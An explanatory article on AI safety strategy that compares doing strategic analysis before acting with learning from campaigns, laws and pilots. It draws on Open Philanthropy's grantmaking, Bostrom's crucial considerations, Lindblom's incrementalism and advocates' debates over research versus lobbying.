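# Learning by acting versus learning by thinking in AI safety strategy

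## Two ways to reduce uncertainty about what helps

AI safety strategy means deciding which laws, research projects and campaigns would lower the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, from criminal misuse to systems that escape human control. People in the field often cannot tell whether a step would help or do harm, and they disagree about how to find out. Some want to think the question through before anyone acts, while others expect to learn more from early campaigns, first laws, experiments on AI models and pilots (limited trials of a policy, used to decide whether to extend it).

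Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would require companies to notify a government agency whenever they start a training run above a certain size. A training run is the long computation, on thousands of specialised chips, that turns a mass of data into a working AI model. Officials would then know who was building the most powerful systems, and could ask about safety tests before a dangerous model reached the public. The 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, makes a similar case for incident reporting, arguing that if companies reported incidents properly, outsiders could see when current safety methods start to fail.

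The same law could do harm. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, counted reporting obligations among the costs that companies feel at once, while a law aimed at future dangers is unlikely to improve anyone's life soon. This gives opponents a grievance and a reason to organise. Leicht, a policy specialist at another think tank, expected the people who had fought California's failed safety bill SB 1047 to be more effective next time, since they would already know each other and which lines of attack to use. If AI safety came to look like the cause of one political party, the other might reject a later and better bill without considering it. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a 2020 account by Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, also raises the concern that tighter rules in the United States and Europe might favour AI development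 in countries with lower safety standards.

### Sign uncertainty and related terms

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action makes the outcome better or worse. A donor who is sure that a reporting requirement helps, but unsure how much, can at worst waste money. If the donor is unsure whether it helps at all or does harm, a donation may make things worse, and a bigger donation may do more harm. Open Philanthropy reported meeting this problem more often in AI governance than in some of its other work, such as grants for technical research, and noted that a modest chance of harm can halve a grant's average value.

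People easily confuse three unknowns about the reporting duty: whether the bill can pass, whether the law would reduce risk once in force, and whether the campaign would do damage even if the bill failed. Vote counts help predict whether the bill can pass. The law's effect becomes visible only after an agency has worked with the reports for a while. Damage from the campaign may stay hidden until somebody introduces the next bill, so it is probably the hardest of the three to learn about in time.

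A reporting duty is an intermediate goal, which people pursue because they think it will improve the final outcome. For Open Philanthropy, the final outcome was a good result from "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Its account gives another intermediate goal that could help or hurt, which is speeding up AI development in general. The resulting growth might make politics less of a fight over fixed shares, but faster development might also leave less time to develop and test safeguards.

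Strategic clarity means knowing enough about which intermediate goals are worth pursuing, and why, to act on them. It requires neither certainty nor agreement among all experts. Muehlhauser, who wrote the funder's account, thought in 2020 that the field mostly lacked it. Two years later, the research group Rethink Priorities tried to provide some with its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which asked 229 people with knowledge of the subject how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals; 107 people replied. Such a survey can show where informed people agree, but it cannot establish that they are right, since few of the goals had a track record to consult.

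The remaining term, crucial consideration, means a fact or argument that, if taken into account, would reverse the judgement of whether an action is worth doing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in a 2007 article, according to the EA Forum's *Crucial consideration*. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the example of a hiker working out how much water to pour away to walk faster, who then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the water calculation no longer matters. For the reporting duty, slightly higher compliance costs than expected are an ordinary consideration, while news that the bill would turn half the legislature against AI safety for a decade could be a crucial one.

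Such considerations can arrive in series, each reversing the one before. Bostrom calls this a deliberation ladder and uses nanotechnology as an example. Nanotechnology promises medicine and clean energy, so we should fund it. It could also yield new weapons, so we should not. But irresponsible people will develop it if responsible people abstain, so we should fund it after all. Several rungs later, the advice is to oppose extra funding. The next rung is that open opposition would alienate the scientists whose cooperation the opponents need, so it would be better to befriend them and press for safeguards from within. This is close to the worry about the reporting duty, since in both cases people may be right about the danger and still hurt their cause by campaigning on it. Bostrom adds that there is no clear reason to think the ladder stops at that rung.

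Such reversals seem rarer in ordinary life. Bostrom, who gave the field its vocabulary for distrusting first impressions, says this is partly because billions of people have already tried to live well and have had a great deal of feedback. This is an argument for learning from experience, but its application to AI strategy is limited because nobody has experienced a world with transformative AI.

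### Analysis, action and watching events

Analysis here means learning without intervening, through argument, models, history and forecasting. Someone analyzing the reporting duty might reason about what companies would gain by hiding a run, model how much warning an agency would get, study how reporting rules worked in the nuclear or chemical industry, or forecast how many runs will cross the threshold in three years.

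Action means changing something and observing the result. An agency could invite a few companies to report voluntarily for a year, a campaign could test its arguments in one state before going national, or a legislature could pass a narrow first law. Experiments on AI systems also count as action, even though researchers run them, because they involve changing a system and observing its response. Both researchers and advocates can therefore use either method, and an advocate who spends a month reading about nuclear inspections is doing analysis.

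People can also reduce uncertainty without acting or analysis, by watching events. As companies release new models, other countries pass laws, and accidents happen or don't, anyone who pays attention learns more. This takes little effort, but the watcher doesn't choose which questions get answered, or when, and seldom finds out what would have happened under a different policy.

Climate economists have a similar scheme. *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy*, by Hwang, Tol and Hofkes, distinguishes information that arrives whatever a government does, information from experimenting with policy, and information from research the government funds. The paper calls this research "active learning", which is nearly the opposite of what an advocate would mean by the term. In its model, a government sets a carbon tax and a research budget together. Under the best plan, it spends far more on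 climate research than governments do now, uncertainty shrinks faster, and the tax is lower. The paper also recounts an older result that giving up some present benefit for information can be worthwhile, especially when uncertainty is large or the time horizon is long. For strategists who believe that uncertainty about AI is large and time is short, the first condition favors doing so but the second does not. The comparison is loose because the government in the model is learning one physical quantity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, and better temperature measurements help with that. No comparable instrument can measure whether a bill will harden its opponents.

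Most real work mixes these ways of learning. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations funded a task force on the spread of nuclear weapons, which presented its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later recalled that he and Lugar had built a consensus within three to four weeks. Congress then created a programme that had helped eliminate more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. The programme changed several times and expanded to other weapons and countries. Open Philanthropy recounts the episode only as an example of governance with a large effect, but it is also a case where an event that no strategist had arranged was followed within a year by an analysis and a law.

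So the dispute is over how much analysis should come before the first attempt, and how a small field should divide its money and staff between analysis and action. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found no consensus on what the field had done wrong. Some blamed too much reliance on theoretical argument, others an unhelpful push for a pause in AI development. A handful objected to the interview project itself because they thought people in AI safety already spend too long on theories of how they might have an impact. The sample was small and, as McLean warns, not representative, but the complaints point in opposite directions.

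### When information is worth paying for

Decision theorists have a test that applies to both analysis and action. A Stanford teaching slide, *Value-of-Information*, gives its main point: "There is no value-of-information if you will not change your decision." *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, a paper on the Great Barrier Reef, traces the test to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer at Harvard in 1961.

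Suppose a senator will vote for the reporting duty whether it costs each company $50,000 or $500,000 a year. Even an excellent study of compliance costs has no value for that vote. But if the same senator would vote no on learning that companies would move their training abroad, evidence on that question does have value. The value grows with the chance that the evidence will change the vote and with how much better the changed vote would be. It has to be weighed against the money and time needed to get the evidence. Even a perfect study has no value if it arrives after the vote, unless another vote is coming.

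The slide adds that free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off. But getting information through political action usually has a downside. When a bill fails, its sponsors learn who their opponents are, but the opponents also learn who their allies are, which helps them fight the next bill. Analysis has a less obvious downside, since companies keep training models while the analysts work.

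*When do we need more data*, a primer on the method for ecologists, also requires the user to first write down the objectives and the possible actions. A park manager can usually do that, but people in AI safety who have not settled whether faster AI development is good or bad will struggle to say which decision a new fact would change.

### Who is trying to learn, and what divides them

Funders such as Open Philanthropy decide which of these efforts get money. Research institutes such as GovAI, which began at Oxford, and CSET at Georgetown University produce much of the analysis. Advocacy groups like CeSIA make their case to officials and the press. AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the systems, run many of the experiments on them and lobby on AI laws. Governments write those laws, and several have founded AI safety institutes to build their own expertise.

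The non-commercial side is small. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that roughly 45 organisations and 500 people work on AI safety governance worldwide, with about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in the United States. For comparison, the essay cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, which found that 84 of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

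Maas (2022), in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, sorted the views in this field into fifteen. On the question of how to learn, three positions matter most:

- Analysis first: in the slogan Maas gives this view, "We remain too uncertain to meaningfully or safely act", so research should find the right goals before anyone campaigns for them.
- Act now: the field already knows enough to back basic safety measures, political will is what it lacks, and putting the measures in place is how it will learn whether they suffice.
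- Prepare and wait: build institutions and draft proposals today, and save the political fight for a time when events have made lawmakers receptive.

The last of these involves waiting, but there can be work to do in the meantime, and the wait may be short. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 paper, starts from profound uncertainty about what transformative AI will do and concludes that governments must start building the capacity to govern it immediately, because that takes years. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026), Leicht expected a brief opening right after that year's US midterm elections.

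The camps disagree most clearly about timing. The head of CeSIA thinks a catastrophe could plausibly be only a few years away. Leicht assumes the dangers will grow fairly smoothly, with medium-sized harms alerting the public along the way, and grants that the argument for waiting is weaker if the dangers increase suddenly. Maas tentatively prefers a portfolio of approaches, but would turn to regulation written specifically for future systems if time were extremely short and the chances of making AI safe were reasonably good.

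They also disagree about whether an early defeat does lasting damage. Leicht thinks it does. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* replies that AI policy is already partisan and the existing rules are already flawed, so waiting would protect little. The essay reserves research for open questions, such as whether digital minds could be sentient, and describes further study of well-understood risks as a form of avoidance. Those who put analysis first would answer that people can understand a risk without knowing whether a given remedy would help or harm.

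The result of an action can also be hard to interpret. When a bill fails, its supporters can blame the wording, the timing, their allies or the industry's money, and each explanation implies a different next step.

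## The case for analysis before action

People who favor analysis before action argue that nobody knows whether many interventions in AI governance would help or harm, and that some mistakes last because laws and rivalries between states are hard to reverse. Even a mistake that can be corrected uses up some of lawmakers' attention and the trust of anyone who took the advice. Advocates may also learn little from acting. If they cannot tell why their bill failed, they have learned little from it and may have used up goodwill they needed for the next one. A year's work by a few researchers is a small effort compared with these losses, so thinking first looks like a sensible precaution.

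### What the insurance is worth

Open Philanthropy illustrated the first step with two hypothetical grants of $1 million each. One has a 40% chance of creating 100 units of social benefit and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 40 units on average. The other has the same chance of creating that benefit, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its average value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, half that of the first grant, even though it is twice as likely to do good as harm.

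If a perfect study could show in advance whether the risky grant would do harm, the funder would withhold the money in the harmful cases, and the average would rise from 20 units to 40. The study would then be worth as much as the grant itself. A study that identified only half of the harmful cases would raise the average to 30. But the opportunity may lose value while the researchers work. If it loses more than half its value during the perfect study, or more than a third during the imperfect one, the funder would do better to make the grant immediately.

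The value of a study also depends a lot on how long the harm lasts. If the funder could spot trouble early and limit the damage to 10 units, the risky grant would be worth 38 units without a study, and even a perfect study could add only 2. So the argument for analysis is strong when mistakes are permanent but quite weak when people can notice and reverse them.

Flynn, who recruited researchers for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave two reasons to expect lasting mistakes in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Flynn argued that a legislature is unlikely to pass the exact opposite of a law that the same people recently lobbied for, and that an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. Still, legislatures do amend laws, and some laws expire on a set date, so the risk of a lasting mistake varies by proposal.

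### Finding the sign first

Bostrom argued in 2014 that even small, obvious improvements can do more harm than good. Suppose a secretary in Oxford's computer science department saves colleagues a little time by setting up a mailing list, so they no longer have to type in every address. If the department's research brings advanced AI closer, and the world needs more time to prepare for it, the mailing list may have made things slightly worse.

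Bostrom suggested first working out whether it would be good or bad to have more of a few broad quantities, or "signposts", and leaving until later the question of how anyone could influence them. A signpost is useful if people can tell which actions would increase it and have strong reasons to think that more of it is good, or bad. "Expected value" is a poor signpost because nobody can see how a particular action affects it. The number of people in a lecture hall is also a poor one because, although it is easy to count, it is hard to say whether more would be better. Bostrom tentatively favoured slower progress in computer hardware, somewhat slower progress towards AI, faster work on controlling it, and more international cooperation. He found it very hard to tell whether more economic growth would be good or bad.

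Chess players cannot calculate every line to the end of the game, so they look ahead a dozen or so moves and judge the resulting position by features such as the number of pieces and the safety of the king. They know roughly how much each feature matters because strong players have learned it over many games. AI strategists who judge situations in a similar way have no comparable experience to draw on, so they must work out by argument how much each feature matters.

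Bostrom recommended that anyone who suspects they have missed a crucial consideration avoid hasty steps, especially irrevocable ones, and pay for more analysis. But if each new argument can reverse the last, more analysis may keep changing the recommendation without bringing it closer to the truth. Bostrom recognized this problem and advised people to change their plans less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, since another may follow. He also wanted society to build its general capacity to deliberate wisely, which seemed good under most of the arguments.

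### Untangling the questions

Flynn's essay described how analysis was supposed to lead to action. The big questions of AI strategy were too vague and entangled for most existing research methods, so somebody first had to break them down into questions that a lawyer, an economist or a China specialist could study. Flynn called this "disentanglement research". The specialists' answers would lead to policy recommendations, and only then could large numbers of people put them into practice.

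In 2017 Flynn thought it was unclear whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up national AI laboratories, or make developers strictly liable for accidents. Flynn wanted advocates to make only a few safe policy recommendations until the overall picture was clear, and reported that the community widely agreed. Flynn advised them to use the meantime to build skills and take influential jobs, especially in the US federal government, because they might have only a short time to act when the opportunity came.

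Flynn acknowledged that the plan's weak point was how few people could do the untangling. Flynn had tried and failed, could not say what made others good at it, and knew of no way to identify them except by their past success. Many people were therefore waiting for a few to finish. Flynn has since marked the essay "No longer endorsed".

### What the research produced

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) reported very little consensus among experienced people in the field on which goals would do more good than harm. Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance, had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with them. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Many policies affect the speed of AI progress, if only as a side effect,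 so people who disagree about speed will often disagree about the policies too.

Muehlhauser thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion. Muehlhauser and several others had tried to provide strategic clarity through research, but it was unclear whether they had achieved much. It is very hard for such work to be correct, convincing and thorough enough to guide a decision all at once. Funders also struggled to delegate it to outsiders, because researchers who care mainly about the very long run approach questions differently. Muehlhauser guessed that only a few thousand people worldwide would describe themselves that way.

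Narrower research had gone better. The work that Muehlhauser found especially informative included forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive and CSET's studies of the computer chip supply chain.

This record counts against putting analysis first, but it counts for less if little effort had gone into analysis. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a 2026 guide from a careers advice organisation, estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated work on the big strategic questions about AI, so perhaps too few people have tried the method. But the guide also warns that these researchers often cannot check their conclusions against reality, a problem that hiring more of them would not fix.

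Muehlhauser advised most people who wanted to do this research to study widely, talk to veterans, and first get experience inside a government or a leading AI company, ideally both. So even a funder who wanted more analysis thought that analysts needed knowledge they could not get from study alone. People who want to think first can take this advice without giving up their main argument, because a job in a government department carries much less risk than a campaign.

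### Asking the field

In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities used the more direct method of asking people, in a survey on intermediate goals commissioned by Open Philanthropy. It also asked respondents for their "theory of victory" (their main plan for getting humanity safely through the arrival of transformative AI), how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, and when they expected transformative AI to arrive.

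Rethink Priorities announced the survey without publishing the results. Readers had to request access to a folder and follow a policy on what they could share. It later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed, but it kept the policy. A funder worried about sign uncertainty would most want to know which goals the respondents thought might do harm and where they disagreed, but those answers have stayed out of open debate. This limits how much the survey can improve strategic clarity, since it is hard to convince people with findings they cannot freely discuss.

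The survey also aged quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and lawmakers in several countries soon took an interest in AI. A researcher at Rethink Priorities later commented that these events had opened policy windows (short periods in which lawmakers are willing to act), so readers might notice odd omissions in the survey. The researcher still thought it was a good overview for people who already knew the basics.

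A published survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), *New Survey*, found much more agreement, but on an easier question. The researchers asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that companies might adopt, such as assessing risks before releasing a model or letting outsiders audit it. For 49 of the practices, most respondents agreed that companies should adopt them. But someone can think audits are good practice and still fear that a campaign to make them compulsory would backfire.

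### Muehlhauser's change of mind

In 2020 Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of goals that it thought clearly worth pursuing, because its expectations were still changing too much. In April 2023, Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a personal list of policies that would probably reduce the risk. By then he was also on the board of the AI company Anthropic.

Several of the ideas would control who could build frontier models, the most capable ones. The government would track advanced chips, and companies would need a licence to gather large numbers of them or to develop a frontier model. Other ideas would require strong security against theft, safety tests with an independent auditor, and reports of certain incidents. Muehlhauser also wanted large computing clusters to have a way to shut down quickly.

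It is unclear how much of this change came from analysis. Muehlhauser wrote that much had changed since 2021 and that many people had been asking for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI, but explained little of the reasoning behind the list. Muehlhauser also warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, and that any of them could turn out to do net harm "upon further analysis or upon implementation". So Muehlhauser expected to learn from implementing policies as well as from studying them.

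A footnote to the list gives a clearer example of analysis changing a policy view. In 2022 Muehlhauser weakly favoured measures to strengthen the American AI industry, such as subsidies for chip factories and public money for AI research. A year later, because of recent analyses, Muehlhauser weakly expected these measures to do net harm, for example by bringing transformative AI sooner. High-skill immigration might be an exception, because it moves talent between countries instead of creating more of it. Muehlhauser added that more analysis could reverse the judgement again.

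Someone who had lobbied for the subsidies in 2022 because of Muehlhauser's earlier view would have been pushing in the wrong direction according to his later one. That supports thinking first, and the analysis was useful in practice because it helped keep the subsidies off the list. But advocates can't judge how long to wait from a weak opinion that has reversed once and may reverse again.

### Who still puts analysis first

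In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project, known for its detailed forecast *AI 2027*, proposed a way to test policies on paper. A policy's supporters would write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The group thinks that many proposals for handling AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do) fail this test, and that the exercise can also show how to improve them.

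In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest essay for the same group, Marsh reported the results of this kind of thinking. Marsh felt entirely comfortable with only a few specific policies. One was a temporary joint committee of Congress to investigate AGI. Another was a chip policy that combined a register of advanced chips with a plan for refitting data centres so that they could run AI models but not train new ones. Both parts would make a future agreement between the United States and China easier to verify.

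Marsh was unsure about five other commonly proposed policies. Protecting data centres against foreign intelligence services would make it much harder to steal a model, but it could also hide rapid progress from outsiders, and companies that no longer feared theft would have more reason to race ahead. Restricting exports of AI chips would deny China computing power, but it would also encourage smuggling and help China's own chip industry grow, which would make an agreement harder to verify.

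According to Marsh, whether many such policies help or harm depends on which country is more reluctant to make a deal. If China is more reluctant, a stronger American position may persuade it to negotiate. If both countries want a deal about equally, making the race safer for the United States could leave less room for one. This question is more specific than whether export controls are good or bad, and analysts can at least look for evidence on it.

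Comparing Marsh's conclusions with Muehlhauser's gives a rough idea of whether this kind of analysis converges. Both wanted the government to track advanced chips, and both saw good and bad effects in restricting chip exports. But in 2023 Muehlhauser listed strong security for AI models as a policy that would probably help, and two years later Marsh did not know whether securing data centres against states would help or harm.

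Wrong analysis can also do damage when people believe it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, which predicted imminent global famine. Many Indian states went on to require sterilisation for access to water, electricity or medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy. 80,000 Hours calls the fears wildly overblown and the measures unnecessary and often very harmful. A small trial of the policies might have shown how cruel they were, but only better analysis or the passage of time could have shown that the famine was not coming.

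Forethought, a research group co-founded by the philosopher Will MacAskill, thinks AI might do most AI research within two to eight years. It also thinks nobody yet understands well what the resulting change would look like or how to handle it. Others who share this timeline conclude there is no time left for research.

*Which questions can't we punt*, an essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a co-author from around the start of 2026, argues that strategic analysis is still needed alongside implementation, but that researchers should be selective about it. The essay expects AI systems to greatly increase the world's capacity for strategic research. It guesses that a hundredfold increase might come in about five years, though it could take anywhere from one and a half to fifteen. Until then, it recommends concentrating on decisions that people will have to make before the increase,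 such as how to adapt society's checks and balances to AI. Detailed plans for governing outer space can wait, apart from a brief first look in case that judgement is wrong. One of the questions the essay lists as needing answers soon is which early actions will be hard to reverse, and the case for analysis before action assumes that many of them will be.

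## The case for acting in order to learn

People who favor acting first reply that irreversible mistakes are a worry mainly with large steps. If advocates and lawmakers take small steps, watch what happens and correct course, they can recover from mistakes and may learn things they could not have learned by argument alone. Proponents also doubt that anyone can settle the goals beforehand, since people often discover what they want from a policy only when they try to make one work. This view is much older than AI safety.

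### Small steps and quick corrections

In 1959 the American political scientist Charles Lindblom compared two ways of making policy in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'". According to *Muddling Through*, a University of Utah teaching summary, officials using the "root" method first settle their values, then use theory to find the best means of serving them, taking every important factor into account. Officials using the "branch" method compare a few modest changes, choose goals and means together, and rely more on successive comparisons than on theory.

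Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020) reprints Lindblom's four reasons why small changes avoid serious lasting mistakes. Officials know from past steps what similar steps are likely to do. No single step has to solve the whole problem, so they need not make predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. They can test their earlier predictions as they take each new step. And they can often fix an error fairly quickly. A legislature that wanted companies to report their training runs could start with only the very largest runs, review the reports after a year, and then change the threshold.

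Acquisition Talk, a blog about American defence procurement, also describes an institution that demands answers in advance. Before a weapons programme enters full development, its managers must fix its requirements and estimate its lifetime costs. They cannot know these things yet, but they have to write as if they did. Once the programme has its budget, almost no bad news will get it cancelled. According to the blog, the Pentagon probably would not have chosen the F-35 fighter in 2001 if it had known how the project would turn out. The demand for analysis produced false confidence and made mistakes harder to correct.

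The philosopher Karl Popper made a related argument in the 1940s, while trying to explain the rise of totalitarian states. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted reformers to change one institution at a time to address a concrete problem, such as unemployment, and to keep adjusting it in light of the effects. He called this "piecemeal social engineering". If reformers change many institutions at once, they cannot tell which change caused which result. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Popper describes the piecemeal engineer as "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved". That takes some analysis, because the engineer has to form an expectation first.

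Lindblom's method has an advantage for a field that cannot agree on its goals, because its usual test of a good policy is whether analysts agree on it, even if they disagree about what it is for. Muehlhauser's colleagues could not agree on whether faster AI progress lowers the risk of catastrophe, but people on both sides of that question might still support incident reporting.

The method also leaves out important possible outcomes. That is usually tolerable when officials adjust a bus subsidy, because they will notice the neglected outcome and deal with it the next year. They may get no second try if the neglected outcome is an AI system that escapes human control. It can also be hard to tell in advance which steps are small. When Popper was writing, he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Soviet programme had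 all the marks of the sweeping, utopian planning he condemned.

Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judged that Lindblom's approach no longer existed as a distinct school but that its main parts were flourishing: searching for options close to current policy, adapting repeatedly, and using the intelligence of many people. The first fits AI safety poorly, because the field had very little current policy to start from when its strategists began this argument.

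### Planning the way governments do

Sam Hilton, who had spent two years researching long-term thinking and advising British officials on it, argued in 2021 that people in AI safety were overlooking methods that governments already used. For example, British climate law sets a target of zero net emissions by 2050. A committee recommends emissions limits for periods five to fifteen years ahead, and ministers then choose measures to meet them. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which covers flood risk until the end of the century, includes several options and allows for changes as the risk changes.

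Hilton also recommended choosing plans that would do acceptably well in many possible futures, even if another plan had a higher expected value. Researchers could agree on what a good world would look like in 20 or 30 years, set ten-year targets, and work out policies from those targets. Hilton wanted the field to take on more non-research projects, partly because these would show sooner whether the work was useful.

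One commenter replied that such methods help people pursue an aim they have already chosen, whereas the research Hilton criticised had mostly tried to choose the right problems. This objection is fair, because AI strategists did not know whether they wanted faster AI, whereas British foresters know that they want healthy forests.

Hilton thought the difficulty was exaggerated, and told Muehlhauser that it had been fairly easy to find goals that seemed good. One was that people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions in a crisis. This led to specific proposals, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software. Muehlhauser answered that several people had done such work in private and had usually persuaded only those who already agreed. Even goals like Hilton's had no consensus behind them, though some doubters thought they would make little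 difference, which is a much milder objection than that they would do harm.

A year later, in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, Hilton (2022) complained that this fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risks, hardly ever paid for new projects to influence policy. Hilton knew of five competent-looking applicants whom the fund had rejected. Its staff said they set a higher bar for policy work than for other grants. Hilton thought that funders were overlooking the risks of refusing, since they could miss a policy window like the one during the COVID pandemic and encourage a culture of "only ever researching and never acting". Hilton added that a grant could make a project safer, for example by paying for a good communications specialist.

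Habryka, the fund manager most sceptical of policy work, replied that attempts to get capable people into government had failed a good number of times, and that many policy people had reported finding it very hard to think clearly once they worked there. If that is common, experience in government may damage people's judgement rather than improve it. Habryka also expected a bad policy project to do more harm than bad technical research. Another manager said the higher bar applied to projects that dealt directly with policymakers, and could think of three grants to such projects in the past year, two of them for new projects.

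In a later comment, Hilton said there had been no shortage of low-risk AI proposals in two years of policy work, and pointed to a database of more than 250 policy ideas on existential risks. But Hilton also thought British AI policy was very unlikely to reduce the danger from AI. Some of these proposals may have been safe because they would change so little. Hilton also reported that a parliamentary group on future generations, which had received one of the fund's grants, won about one policy change for every nine months of work and £35,000 spent. If so, the group had learned how to get its ideas adopted, but the number of changes does not measure how much good they did.

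### Learning to lobby

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. In May 2025, Green-Lowe's *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven essays, urged funders to move money from research to advocacy. Green-Lowe had a stake in that conclusion, since most of the field's large donors had declined to fund the Center and the first essay was partly an appeal for donations to it.

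The main argument was urgency. Green-Lowe estimated that even a bill introduced with massive support in Congress in May 2025 would not produce working rules until about October 2027. If advocates first had to build that support, the rules might not change company behaviour until 2030. Some forecasters expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, in 2027 or 2028. Green-Lowe also wanted the rules in place while governments could still make AI companies obey them.

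One argument against waiting until advocates are more skilled is that they gain skill through practice. Most people with a deep understanding of AI risk are computer scientists or philosophers, and few have much political experience. Green-Lowe thought they could not gain it by writing policy papers, just as a trainee paediatrician could not learn medicine by publishing in journals. Full-time advocates make the same pitch repeatedly, watch politicians' faces, and change the parts that fail. A researcher who occasionally lobbies gets only a couple of attempts before policymakers in Washington move on to another subject.

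Studying past campaigns is a poor substitute for acting, because there are few of them and no two political situations are exactly alike. Beginners worried about making mistakes could start with less controversial policies or in state politics. Green-Lowe saw little point in waiting for a quieter moment, since companies would oppose a serious bill whenever it appeared.

After talking with Republican congressional staff in 2025, Green-Lowe had the impression that they did not mind the idea of reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to see what position the Trump administration would take. An outsider reading party statements might have concluded that they were hostile. Still, staff have reasons to be polite to a visiting lobbyist, so the impression needs checking against what their bosses do.

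In the comments, Green-Lowe described learning about politics as a possible side benefit of advocacy, and doubted that it mattered nearly as much as preventing the release of a dangerous superintelligence. The essays therefore support a narrower case for learning by acting, which is that advocates need practice to become good at advocacy.

### Three researchers for every advocate

To show that the field had neglected this work, Green-Lowe estimated that it had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe sorted people by the job titles listed on relevant organisations' websites and, in some cases, LinkedIn. Fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers, while communications directors and government relations staff counted as advocates. Managers and support staff counted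 towards each group in proportion to the work their organisation did.

The count left out government employees, technical safety researchers and most professors. It also left out the ten people at the Center for AI Policy, because they would probably soon lose their jobs, and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group that mostly studies trends in AI capabilities. Leaving out these two groups hardly affects the result, since counting all of the Center's staff as advocates and all of Epoch's as researchers would give a ratio of about 3.4. Some researchers also do a little lobbying. Green-Lowe assumed that they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective as professionals, and still got a ratio of almost three to one.

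The sorting is the weaker point, since it often relied on a quick judgement from somebody's online biography. Green-Lowe did not publish the list, partly because some organisations prefer not to draw attention to their work on AI risk, but offered to consider sharing it with people who had a good reason to see it.

Green-Lowe compared the two groups to surveyors and carpenters. A surveyor is very useful to a crew of a thousand carpenters, because better plans help all of them. If only two people are available to build houses, both should probably pick up a hammer. The comparison works well for research that helps advocates improve or sell a policy they have already chosen. It works less well for research that might show that the policy does harm, which even a small group of advocates would want to know.

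### Whether the policy is any good

Green-Lowe thought the field had already done enough research to choose some basic policies. One was to make companies get a second opinion, perhaps from an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. Green-Lowe argued that by 2025, anyone who still doubted such measures should have to name a specific drawback that might outweigh the benefits.

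The essays also estimate those benefits in dollars. If each life is worth $1 million, a 0.1% chance of saving a billion people is worth $1 trillion, far more than the roughly $1 billion a year that Green-Lowe expected strict rules to cost the industry. But the calculation leaves out any chance that the rules would make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by helping a less careful developer take the lead. If that chance were 0.05%, the benefit would fall by half, and if it were 0.2%, the rules would do far more harm than good. The compliance cost makes almost no difference, so the case for the rules depends on which of these two very small probabilities is larger, and an advocate does not learn that from meetings with senators.

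Several commenters pressed Green-Lowe on harms of this kind. One thought regulation would shift investment to countries with lighter rules, and another thought American cloud companies might offer Chinese models if they could not easily train their own. Green-Lowe replied that a small loss of American influence was worth it to avoid a large risk of disaster, and that companies already paid heavily to stay in places like Silicon Valley.

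If a company did make a credible threat to leave, Green-Lowe would soften the rules until the threat faded. This is close to Lindblom's method, and so is the provision in the Center's model bill for an office to keep updating the bill's technical thresholds. But companies have an incentive to exaggerate, and Green-Lowe approvingly quoted the head of Anthropic, who had dismissed threats to leave the United States as "theater". Even an honest threat would show only that the rules were expensive to follow.

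Another commenter argued that advocates had already turned Republicans against AI regulation by working through the Biden administration. Green-Lowe thought this opposition was fairly weak, and blamed advocates for supporting an executive order that lacked bipartisan support. Green-Lowe also thought the order would have achieved little by itself, since a company could report alarming test results and release the model anyway. The commenter replied that having to report bad results strongly encourages a company to improve them. President Trump had already repealed the order, so they could not settle the question by watching how companies behaved under it for several years.

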